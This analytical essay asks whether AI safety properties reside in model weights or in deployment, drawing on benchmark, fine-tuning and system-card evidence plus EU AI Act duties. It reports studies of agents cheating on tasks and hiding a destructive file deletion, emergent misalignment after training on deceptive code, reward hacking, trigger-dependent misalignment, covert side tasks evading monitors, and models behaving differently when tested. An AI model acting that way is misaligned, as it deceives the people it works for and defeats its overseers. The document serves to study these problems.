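The bank's past decisions gave some weight to whether an applicant was a foreign worker. Models that received the bank's policy put more weight on ordinary signs of risk, such as the length of the loan, but four of the five put less on foreign-worker status. This drop may come from a tendency in the models' parameters that persists despite the instruction, perhaps from training against discrimination. Weller and Barkett can't rule out that the models follow such policies badly. The weights are also relative, so some of the drop may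 just reflect the rise in the others. Weller and Barkett don't regard a close match with the bank's policy as desirable. A model that copied it perfectly would be aligned with the bank's old habits and could discriminate against the applicants.

### How far a test result carries over

Small average effects are some evidence against the strong use view, but large effects in opposite directions can cancel. Better evidence is that differences between models often persist when the scaffold changes. In Gringras's experiment, Opus led the four other models that took all the same tests by at least 10 points, whether the models were asked directly, run with ReAct or run with the critic. The scaffolds and questions were the same for every model, so this lead would be a strange coincidence if safe behaviour depended only on the scaffold and the task. Something in Opus's weights must have helped to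 cause it.

This does not establish that alignment belongs to the trained model. A high score on TruthfulQA may show only that a model knows more facts, and none of these experiments tested whether a model pursues an aim against its instructions.

Under map-reduce, Opus led Llama by only about 2 points. Gringras estimated how reliably the models' overall scores would distinguish them with different scaffolds and benchmarks, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The estimate was 0.25, but with only five models, the plausible range ran from 0 to 0.88. This estimate is too uncertain to support a deployment decision, and Gringras recommends testing each configuration separately.

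Developers can't limit retesting to scaffolds that cut up or rewrite the model's input. The critic scaffold left the input whole and changed the overall average by less than a point, but it lowered accuracy on the BBQ questions that had a definite answer from 85% to 68%. Gautam and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they compared Borealis and Gemma 3 for the Norwegian public sector. Which model was safer depended on the kind of scenario and on how they measured risk.

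### What short tests leave out

Almost all of these results come from single questions or brief exchanges. Gringras used simple default scaffolds, without the search tools and memory of commercial products. Gringras measured bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals, but not deception or help with weapons.

Short tests are also bad at finding rare failures. If a model does something terrible once in 10,000 requests, a 500-question benchmark has about a 5% chance of catching it. A product that handles a million requests would produce a hundred such failures every day.

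Long tasks raise a different problem. If an agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of its steps, and the mistakes are independent, it has a 63% chance of making at least one in a task of 100 steps. The mistakes may not be independent, because an agent might notice an early one and repair it, or build everything else on it. Its score on single questions doesn't show which it would do.

A hospital's record would also depend on its mix of cases. When Wind and colleagues supplied no extra text, 33 of the 34 models chose a high-risk option on the worst question. A hospital that saw many cases like that one would have a much worse record than the average suggests. The record would also depend on whether radiologists caught the errors, but no radiologist acted on these answers. Similarly, no patient used the checks that Claude offered in Vishwarupe and colleagues' transcripts.

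A model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. Gringras cites evidence that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Changing the scaffold within a benchmark may not expose such a difference in behavior, because every version could still look like a test.

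## Experiments that change the model's weights

Researchers can also give the same test to two models that differ only in their weights. They usually get such a pair by fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights by training it further for a narrower task. If the prompts, sampling rule and scoring stay the same, any difference in behaviour too large to be chance must come from the weights.

### Ordinary fine-tuning and lost refusals

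Companies often build a legal or medical assistant by fine-tuning a general chatbot on examples from their own field. The chatbot's developer has already trained it to refuse requests for help with crimes, and the new training can weaken those refusals even if none of the examples is harmful. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) credits Qi and colleagues with first showing this, in 2023. After they fine-tuned a leading model on a standard set of instructions and answers, it complied with more harmful requests than before.

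Seth and colleagues used their own software, SafeTune, to measure the effect in four small open models. They calculated each model's average refusal rate over seven sets of harmful requests, before and after a single pass through ordinary training data. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

| Model | Refused before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
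| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Fifteen of the 16 fine-tuned models refused less than their originals. Training on general instructions reduced refusals most consistently, perhaps because nearly every example shows an assistant doing what a user asks. The effect of the code data depended almost entirely on the model. It left Qwen3's refusal rate unchanged but cut Llama 3.2's to 13.6%, so a developer can't tell from the training data alone how much refusals will fall.

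These are single runs with one training recipe, and a refusal rate is a crude measure of safety, since a model that refused everything would score 100%. Refusal rates also varied across the seven sets of requests. The medical version of Llama 3.1 refused 79.5% of the requests in one set and 22.1% in another.

Changing a model's weights again after fine-tuning can restore some of the refusals it lost. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 consultations between doctors and patients. The model's score on medical exam questions barely changed, but its refusal rate on one benchmark fell from 87% to 57.5%. They then blended its weights, layer by layer, towards those of a safer reference model, which took a few seconds. The refusal rate rose to 72% with the same prompts and no added filter or instruction.

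### Medical versions of the same model

Fine-tuned models made for the same purpose can differ widely in safety. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,100 dangerous medical questions on subjects such as covert poisoning, deliberate overdose and drug interactions, phrased as a clinician or student might ask them. The *unsafe response rate* is the percentage of these questions that a model answers with unsafe medical content, as judged by GPT-5.

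The general chat version of Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe responses 1.6% of the time, or in about 18 answers. A medical version called UltraMedical did so 61.2% of the time, or in about 673 answers, most of which gave concrete, usable guidance. Another medical version of Llama 3.1 had a rate of 4.8%, so medical fine-tuning alone can't explain UltraMedical's result.

Li and colleagues tested finished models that different teams had published, so they didn't control the training data, the method or even the starting point. Their comparison shows that the weights matter a great deal, but not which part of the training made the difference. Two medical models from the Aloe series, one built on Llama 3.1 and the other on Qwen2.5, had similar rates (23.9% and 22.6%), although the general chat versions of Llama and Qwen had very different ones (1.6% and 20.7%). We would expect this if the later training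 largely determined how the model handled these questions, but two models are only weak evidence.

*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) reports much smaller effects from fine-tuning models of one to three billion parameters on medical, legal and financial data. Among the models that began with safety training, compliance with harmful requests rose by 3.3 percentage points on average, and by 10.3 in the worst combination. Mixing examples of harmless conversation into the training data, which should have helped, raised compliance by a further 9.6 points on average.

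An earlier version of the scoring had shown a collapse in one model's safety. The software looked for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" and missed them when the model used a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one, so it counted refusals as compliance. Correcting this cut the model's measured rate of harmful compliance several-fold. It is probably worth reading some of a model's answers before accepting a report that its safety has collapsed.

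### Measuring drift

Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, give an exact definition of how far fine-tuning changes a model outside its new task. The developer first chooses a set of reference prompts on which the model should stay the same. Write θ₀ for the original weights and Δθ for the change. The *off-target drift* is

*D*(Δθ) = the average over reference prompts *x* of KL(*p*₀(· | *x*) ‖ *p*₁(· | *x*)),

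where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the output probabilities of the original and the fine-tuned model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

On those prompts, the average probability of any unwanted kind of output can rise by at most √(*D*/2), where *D* is the drift. Suppose a model used to refuse a request 90% of the time and now refuses it 60% of the time. Counting only whether it refuses, *D* is about 0.23, so the formula allows compliance to rise by up to 34 percentage points, compared with the actual rise of 30.

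For small changes, the drift is roughly ½ Δθᵀ*F*Δθ, where the Fisher information matrix *F* measures how sensitive the outputs are to each direction of change. Suppose a model has two weights, with sensitivities of 100 and 0.01. Moving the first weight by 0.1 produces a drift of 0.5, while moving the second by the same amount produces only 0.00005. Jung and colleagues use this formula to select training examples that improve performance on the new task mainly by moving the weights in directions that have little effect on the outputs.

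*D* can be calculated only after somebody chooses the reference prompts, and low drift on one set doesn't guarantee low drift on another. Seth and colleagues found a similar difference between prompt sets when they fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its decisions improved, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts designed to elicit unfair lending, it stopped refusing altogether, and the share of answers that gave reasons such as sex or religion rose from 67% to 96%.

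Seth and colleagues call this a collapse in refusals, which seems too strong, because the original model had refused only 8.3% of those prompts. Their percentages fit a test of 24 prompts, which would mean that refusals fell from two to none. The increase in answers with biased reasons, from 16 to 23, would be better evidence that something had changed.

### Emergent misalignment

A model that refuses less may simply have become more obedient. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this greater obedience from *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task produces misaligned behaviour on many unrelated prompts.

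In a 2025 paper, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote programs with security holes without telling the user. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, and some recommended that AI enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

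Two of their controls help to explain the cause. A model fine-tuned on secure code stayed normal, so training on code in general was not the cause. Another model, trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class, also stayed normal. The assistant's deception of the user in the original examples therefore seems to have mattered. A further model, trained to comply with harmful requests, did comply more often but gave far fewer misaligned answers to the open questions, so a model can lose its refusals without developing the same degree of emergent misalignment.

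*Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes an experiment closer to how companies train their models. Researchers took a model in the class of Opus, one of Anthropic's larger models, and trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the model does tasks and earns rewards for good results. Many of the tasks came from Anthropic's production training but had flaws that let a model earn the reward by cheating. The model learned to cheat, and the effects went beyond cheating. The researchers think a real training run could plausibly look like this at a company that had made no serious effort to prevent cheating.

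### Explanations by personas

The most popular explanation is that training on human text teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning changes which of them it plays. Marks and colleagues explain the Assistant in the same way.

A simplified calculation shows how a few examples could have such a broad effect. Suppose a model starts out 99% likely to play a helpful character and 1% likely to play a malicious one, and that the malicious character is 50 times as likely to hide a security hole in a program. If the model updated its odds by Bayes' rule, one example of a hidden hole would raise the malicious character's share from 1% to 34%, and a second would raise it to 96%. That character would then answer questions about ruling the world as well. If the user had asked for the flawed code, both characters would be about equally likely to write it, and the share would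 stay at 1%. (Real training is not this tidy. Betley and colleagues' model still gave normal answers to most questions.)

Some evidence from inside the models fits this account. In 2025 Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for *features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular kinds of content. They found that a feature linked to morally dubious characters was much more active in misaligned models, and that weakening it made those models' answers more normal. The title of *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) states the stronger conclusion that the relevant patterns exist before fine-tuning begins.

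In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. They also found that fine-tuning shifted this activity in fairly similar ways on the training prompts and on the unrelated test questions. We would expect both results if fine-tuning strengthened something already in the weights. But the first result could also arise because some questions give a model more opportunity to give a misaligned answer.

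### How reliable the effect is

Researchers disagree about how easily emergent misalignment occurs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes it as robust across model families and sizes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites an attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein to reproduce it in 12 open-weight models. Only two, mostly among the largest, became misaligned consistently when the researchers repeated the training. Both papers could be right if the effect is possible in most model families but unpredictable in any given training run.

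*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that minor properties of the training data made a large difference. A handful of good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length as well as content. When the lengths matched, further training could switch the models back and forth between misaligned and aligned. The paper also found only limited evidence for stable internal signs of misalignment, which counts against the simplest version of the persona explanation.

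According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, other researchers have shown that the measured rates also shift substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge model or threshold. A damaged model that writes nonsense may look misaligned too. The paper therefore proposes a benchmark that covers eight kinds of misbehaviour, compares each harmful dataset with a matching harmless one, and reports whether the model has become less capable or less coherent.

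These problems make it unwise to quote 20% as the rate at which narrow training corrupts models, but they do much less to weaken the claim that such training sometimes corrupts them. Differences in scoring can't explain why the same questions produced misaligned answers after training on deceptive code but not after training on code that the user had asked for.

### How often agents cheat

The open questions test only what a model writes. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests what models do as agents, including how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent told to free up space in a shared cache. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and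 finished without reporting this.

Among the 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. This gap doesn't come from one or two unusual scenarios. The cheating rate in a scenario can't exceed 100%, so to average 62.8% across the 25 scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of them. Astra's 0.8% average means it cheated in at most about a fifth of its runs in any one scenario.

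This comparison is less controlled than the fine-tuning experiments because models from different companies also differ in architecture, size and any filters the companies run. The results are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. Faisal adds that Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

A model with a low cheating score may not do well on every safety test. Google's newest Gemini models cheated more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's best, but they were among the strongest at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. If these results reflect tendencies in the weights, those tendencies are separate, and a single label such as "aligned" would hide their differences.

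The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a much narrower range in July 2026, using cybersecurity tasks and older models. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI concluded the cheating rate depends substantially on how a developer trains a model, not only on how capable the model is.

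AISI thinks some of this cheating may have come from models misunderstanding the rules. When AISI asked the models about their attempts, they called the behaviour wrong less than half the time and often described it as allowed. Clearer rules would fix a misunderstanding but wouldn't stop a model that was aiming for a high score.

### From changed behaviour to tendencies

The experiments support the model view mainly because the changes in behaviour spread to subjects that the training data didn't cover. New behaviour alone would not be enough to support it, because new scaffolds also produce new behaviour. The ordinary code data contained no requests for help with crimes, and the insecure programs contained nothing about ruling the world, yet behaviour on those subjects changed. Only the weights connect the training to the test, so the change must have spread through them. For the subjects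 tested, this satisfies the rule adapted from Lewis for when a tendency belongs to the weights.

The inference is stronger for some tendencies than for others. There is very good evidence that weights hold a tendency to refuse. But a model without that tendency may have no goals of its own and just do whatever its user asks. Emergent misalignment is closer to the kind of misalignment the model view describes, since nobody asked for the hostile answers. Even so, a model's writing about enslaving humanity in reply to a question doesn't show that it would pursue this outcome, or look for another route if somebody blocked the first. Agents that cheat do pursue an outcome, but it is usually a finished task or a high score.

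A defender of the use view can reply that researchers measured each of these tendencies in a particular setting and might have found something different in another. There is good evidence for this. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents which rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate cheat successfully. A blog post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), reports tentative results in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although the two tie at 4.1% on Gray Swan's test.

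peralice also added one sentence to a prompt, which told the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour:

| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The setting evidently matters a lot for Fable 5.2. But the same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1, so the response to the setting depends on the weights. The choice of model accounts for 76% of the variation in these four rates, the sentence for 15%, and the interaction between the two for 8%. The exact shares mean little because they come from a single environment.

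A model's behaviour can only be tested in particular settings, but this doesn't show that its weights have no tendencies, since the same argument would apply to a car's brakes. Mechanics can only test brakes on particular roads, and the stopping distance depends on the surface. If a garage fits new brake pads and the car then takes twice as long to stop on every road the mechanics try, the new pads are worse. The mechanics don't need to test every road to conclude this, though they should be careful about ice if they have only tried dry tarmac. Most of the fine-tuning experiments used plain chat prompts, so they are better evidence of a tendency across subjects than across scaffolds. Running an original model and its fine-tuned version through Gringras's four scaffolds would directly test for a tendency across scaffolds.

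The use view has a better reply, which is that a tendency is not yet a good or bad outcome. Li and colleagues count a detailed answer about a toxic dose as unsafe, which is sensible for a product open to the public. A toxicologist at a poisons centre may need exactly that answer, and a refusal could cost a patient's life. In a locked system for such specialists, some of UltraMedical's 673 "unsafe" answers might be useful ones. (Others would be indefensible anywhere, since the questions also cover sexual assault and chemical weapons.)

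This reply successfully defends the weak use view, because no measurement of a tendency includes the people a product will serve or the harm it could do them. It doesn't defend the strong view, because someone who chooses UltraMedical for the poisons centre, or rejects it for a public website, is relying on a fact about its weights that holds in both places. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told TechCrunch that users want to know there is "reasonable alignment in there by default". That remark would be meaningless on the strong view, but a customer choosing between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash would understand it.

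Tests that change the weights may still miss tendencies. In one experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and its answers to other questions were misaligned only when the trigger was there. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites later work by Dubiński and colleagues on three methods that developers use to reduce misalignment. The methods reduced it, but some of the remaining misalignment appeared only in response to triggers, including harmless prompts. A developer who tested such a model without the trigger would find no misalignment, even though the weights still held the tendency.

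## What a developer can certify before the use is known

Most developers have to describe a model before they know who will use it. A customer may later add a scaffold, pick a threshold or fine-tune the weights, and the developer may never hear about it. She can still put her name to some statements, but they need different evidence:

- **A measurement** gives the performance of particular weights on a stated population, under stated conditions.
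- **A conditional promise** has the form "if the deployer ensures A, then B holds".
- **A safety claim** is a judgement that a given use is acceptable, considering what it may do to the people it affects.

A measurement needs a test that others could repeat, using cases the model didn't see in training. A conditional promise also needs an argument that B follows from A, and a way for the deployer to find out whether A is true. A safety claim needs facts that don't exist until there is a use: whom it affects, what happens when the model is wrong, and who would notice. It also needs somebody to decide how much harm is tolerable, because testing can't settle that.

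A manufacturer of steel rods is in a similar position. It can measure the load at which a rod bends and promise that a shelf of a given design will hold 50 kg, but it can't judge whether the customer should put that shelf above a baby's cot.

### A certificate for the readmission model

As an invented example, suppose the developer of the readmission model held out the records of 10,000 patients from five hospitals, and none of these patients got a home visit. The model gave 1,000 of them a risk close to 30%, and 304 of those were readmitted. The developer can certify, before knowing how the model will be used, that the true rate for such patients is probably between 28% and 33%, allowing for chance.

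She can't sign the same statement for patients over 90. Only 40 of the 1,000 were that old, and 15 of them returned, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 53%.

She can also make clinics a conditional promise. Suppose that patients with a given score who get no visit are readmitted at a rate within 3 percentage points of that score, that a visit costs 100, and that it always prevents a readmission costing 1,000. Then visiting everyone who scores above 10% costs at most 30 more per patient than the best rule the clinic could base on the same scores. The clinic makes a wrong choice only when the score and the true rate fall on opposite sides of 10%. The true rate is then within 3 points of 10%, so the mistake costs at most 0.03 × 1,000 = 30.

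This is arithmetic, so the developer can certify it without knowing which clinic will read it. But the clinic has to establish that the conditions hold, and the one about visits probably doesn't. If a visit prevents only half of readmissions, the break-even risk rises from 10% to 20%. A clinic that kept the 10% threshold would then spend 100 on a patient with a 12% risk and save 60 on average.

The condition about return rates is easiest to check before the programme starts, because visits change the outcomes. The clinic could run the model for a few months without acting on its scores, then compare them with outcomes, though it would need about 900 patients with scores near 30% to estimate their return rate to within 3 percentage points. If it waited until the programme had begun and withheld visits from 900 such patients, it would lose 200 on each, or 180,000 in total.

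| Statement | Can the developer sign it now? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| At these five hospitals, patients with scores near 30% returned 30.4% of the time | Yes | Nothing |
| The scores are as accurate for patients over 90 | No | Several hundred more such patients |
| If the conditions hold, the 10% rule costs at most 30 per patient more than the best rule | Yes | Nothing |
| The conditions hold at this clinic | No | The clinic's own records and a trial of its visits |
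| The clinic's programme is safe | No | Evidence on whom the visits miss, whether they do harm, and who acts when the model fails |
| The insurer's use is acceptable | No | A decision about whether insurers may refuse people on this basis |

The certificate has to identify the exact weights, because even fine-tuning that looks harmless can change a model's behavior. It should also give the dates of the records, since a hospital's patients and treatments change over time.

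The insurer could rely on the same measurement and a similar guarantee. If the scores are accurate to within 3 percentage points, refusing everyone above 20% costs the insurer at most 0.03 × 1,250 = 37.50 more per applicant than the best rule. The measurement and the guarantee would both be correct, but neither would protect the people the insurer refuses, and calibration guarantees have the same limit.

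### Parts made before their use is known

Engineers in other industries have long had to make parts for products that don't exist yet. The car-safety standard ISO 26262 has a procedure for this, called the *safety element out of context*. The maker of a part writes down its assumptions about the vehicle, such as how quickly another component will cut the power after a fault. It designs and tests the part on those assumptions, then gives the carmaker the list of assumptions with the part. The carmaker checks each assumption against the real vehicle and has to change the part or the vehicle if one is false.

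McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) say in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that this is difficult in practice. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A manufacturer might fit one motor to each wheel, fit one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels with one or two motors. The same fault can have different effects in these designs. A car slows down if its only motor cuts out, but if one of two wheel motors cuts out, the other may pull the car to one side. McDermid and colleagues found that covering all the possible arrangements was more complex than analysing one actual design.

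Unlike a motor, which has a handful of plausible arrangements, a language model has too many for anyone to list, so its developer can't follow the procedure in full. She can still do the most important part, which is to write the assumptions down where the next company will have to read them.

McDermid and colleagues call the traditional approach *downstream safety*, because engineers assess a product where people will use it. In their example, a humanoid robot in a care home works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people most at risk are maintenance staff, who need to be able to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach. Engineers who take this approach often write a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment.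 Weights alone have neither, so by that definition nobody can write a complete safety case for them.

McDermid and colleagues use the term *upstream safety* for the testing AI laboratories do to find a model's dangerous abilities before it has any particular application. They want what laboratories learn about a model's limits to inform the analysis of particular applications, such as a language model that plans voyages for autonomous ships.

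Medical device law is stricter than the car standard because the manufacturer has to name the use before selling the device. In the EU, the manufacturer states an intended purpose on the label, in the instructions and in its advertising, and its evidence has to support that purpose. A company that changes the purpose of a device already on the market takes over the manufacturer's duties. In the United States, clearance from the Food and Drug Administration likewise covers a stated intended use, though doctors may generally use a device for something else when treating a patient. A hospital could therefore buy software cleared for planning nurses' calls, and a doctor could use it to decide which patients go home, even though no regulator had seen evidence for that use.

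General-purpose chatbots fit this system badly. A developer that names one intended use describes only a small part of what people will do with the model. If it names every use, it can't have evidence for them all.

### Who answers for what under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, deals with this by giving some duties to whoever makes a general-purpose model and others to whoever puts an AI system to a particular purpose.

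| Company | Main duties | Does it need to know the use? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document training and testing, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data | No |
| Provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | All of the above, and also test the model against attacks, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, protect the weights | No, but it has to consider likely misuse |
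| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, check data, keep logs, allow human oversight, complete an assessment before sale | Yes |
| Company that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose | The duties of a high-risk provider | Yes |

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. It exempts free and open-source models from some of the documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risk.

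The readmission model predicts only one thing, so it isn't general-purpose, and the duties in the first two rows don't apply to it. But the Act also lists some uses as high-risk, including assessing individuals' risk for health insurance and setting their premiums. The clinic's software could also be high-risk under a separate rule if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

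Under Article 25, an insurer that bought a hospital's low-risk planning tool and repurposed it to price policies would become the provider of a high-risk system. The same happens to a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system or sells one under its own name. The original provider then has to cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. This exception gives developers an incentive to rule out high-risk uses in writing, so that they don't have to help a customer who goes ahead anyway. Yet that customer most needs to know the model's limits.

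The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines give an indicative rule for companies that modify a general-purpose model. A company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification.

The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its behaviour changes. Training a model takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations. For a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 9 trillion tokens, that is about 1.6 × 10²³, so the threshold for a modification is a third of that, about 5 × 10²². Fine-tuning the same model on 8,000 medical consultations of 300 tokens each takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations, less than a millionth of the threshold. Yet fine-tuning on that scale can remove many of a model's refusals. A company that fine-tuned the model this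 way would have no obligations under the rules for general-purpose models, although it might still have duties as the provider of a high-risk medical system.

The Code of Practice, also published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers of general-purpose models to show that they comply. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply broadly. A third chapter, on safety and security, covers models with systemic risk. It commits signatories to assess each of these models before release for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Code, but Meta refused.

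The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The duties on most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending package that the Commission proposed in November 2025 delays them until no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws cover. Companies should check the consolidated text before relying on the high-risk dates.

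### What laboratories sign

Laboratories publish *system cards* with their models to describe the tests they ran and what they found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two products with identical weights, contains all three kinds of statement.

Measurements are the clearest thing a developer can certify. Anthropic gave the model harmful requests in seven languages, covering 16 areas of its usage policy. With no added instructions, the model gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time. With the instructions from Anthropic's own chat site, the figure was 99.53%, so harmful responses fell from about 1 in 19 to about 1 in 210. A company that writes its own instructions can't predict its results from either number, though it can reasonably assume that instructions matter.

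Even these figures reflect some judgement about use. In one case the model refused to name an injection dose but described how to make injecting safer. Anthropic, which grades conservatively, notes that many such responses counted against the model even when they discouraged drug use. A clinic for people with addictions, like the poisons centre, might count such an answer as good.

A measurement can also be about something other than what its label suggests. Gray Swan attacked Fable 5.1 by hiding malicious instructions in the material it read during coding tasks, and 9.26% of attempts succeeded. But Fable's filter for cybersecurity had passed 95% of the answered requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Of the 369 requests that Fable answered itself, none led to a successful attack. The 9.26% is therefore mostly a fact about the filter and the older model. (The 369 don't prove that Fable is immune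 either. They are the requests that the filter let through, so they may have been the easier ones.)

Safeguards can lower a product's alignment score. On Anthropic's automated test of misaligned behaviour, Fable with its filters scored as slightly less aligned than Mythos alone, because the older models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

Anthropic's promises about biological weapons are conditional. It assumes the model may be able to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. Its protections include real-time filters, controls on who can bypass them, and security against theft of the weights, and it concludes that with these in place the risk of catastrophe is low but not negligible. Anthropic can keep these protections in place because it runs the model itself, but a developer who sells weights to a hospital can't.

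Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, examined a similar promise about cybersecurity. It spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce attacks on known software flaws, and never got a complete one from Fable alone. In four sessions, the testers did get a working attack by splitting the job into innocent-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have achieved comparable results without Fable. Even so, a promise about what one model will produce doesn't cover what users can build by combining its output with another model's.

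Anthropic also claims that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment of its models "remains low". The argument is in its *Risk Report* (2026), which sets out eight numbered claims and treats internal use of the models separately from customers' use.

One of those claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. To test this, Anthropic measures how often a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. In one test, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time without extended reasoning and 13.9% with it. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, succeeded 15% of the time in both settings, but against a weaker monitor. Anthropic counts its stronger monitor as a reason the risk hasn't grown much. That seems fair for Anthropic's internal use, but another company running the same weights with a weaker monitor, or none, couldn't draw the same conclusion.

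The rating also shows how much a safety claim depends on the kind of judgement Rudner described. In August 2026 Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the "low" rating for the next version. He is less impressed by how Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed a risk threshold: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He adds that most of the resulting decisions are good.

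OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a launch announcement, calls Astra "our most aligned model". This is none of the three kinds of statement, because it specifies no population, condition or use. The announcement also reports a proper measurement. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra did so in 0% of cases. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of runs. No failures in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, while no failures in 10,000 would lower that limit to 0.03%.

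In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found about half as many signs of serious misaligned behaviour in Astra as in Sol. This is good evidence about how Astra behaves in work like that of OpenAI's engineers, but weaker evidence about how it behaves in hospital work. OpenAI also monitors Astra for misalignment whenever customers let it use tools, though the company regards the model's own alignment as the main protection.

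OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on alignment and on *monitorability*, which is roughly how easily an overseer can detect what a model is doing. OpenAI reports that Astra is less monitorable than Sol. A change in the weights can therefore make a safeguard outside the weights less reliable. OpenAI also warns that its alignment results are harder to interpret when a model can detect that it is being tested.

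| Statement | Kind | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 responds harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests | Measurement | Anthropic's prompts and grading, with no added instructions |
| With protections in place, the risk from known biological weapons is low | Conditional promise | Anthropic's filters, access controls and security |
| The risk of catastrophe from misalignment remains low | Safety claim | Tests, monitoring and assumptions about how people use the models |
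| Astra went beyond its target in 0% of cases | Measurement | One evaluation |
| Astra shows about half as many serious warning signs as Sol | Measurement | A simulation of OpenAI's own coding work |
| Astra is "our most aligned model" | None, as stated | Whatever the reader takes "aligned" to mean |

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that developers publish an *alignment profile* instead of a single score, using a standard six-row template that shows the gap between the evidence and any claim about deployment. They also want researchers to compare models in the same fixed scaffolds.

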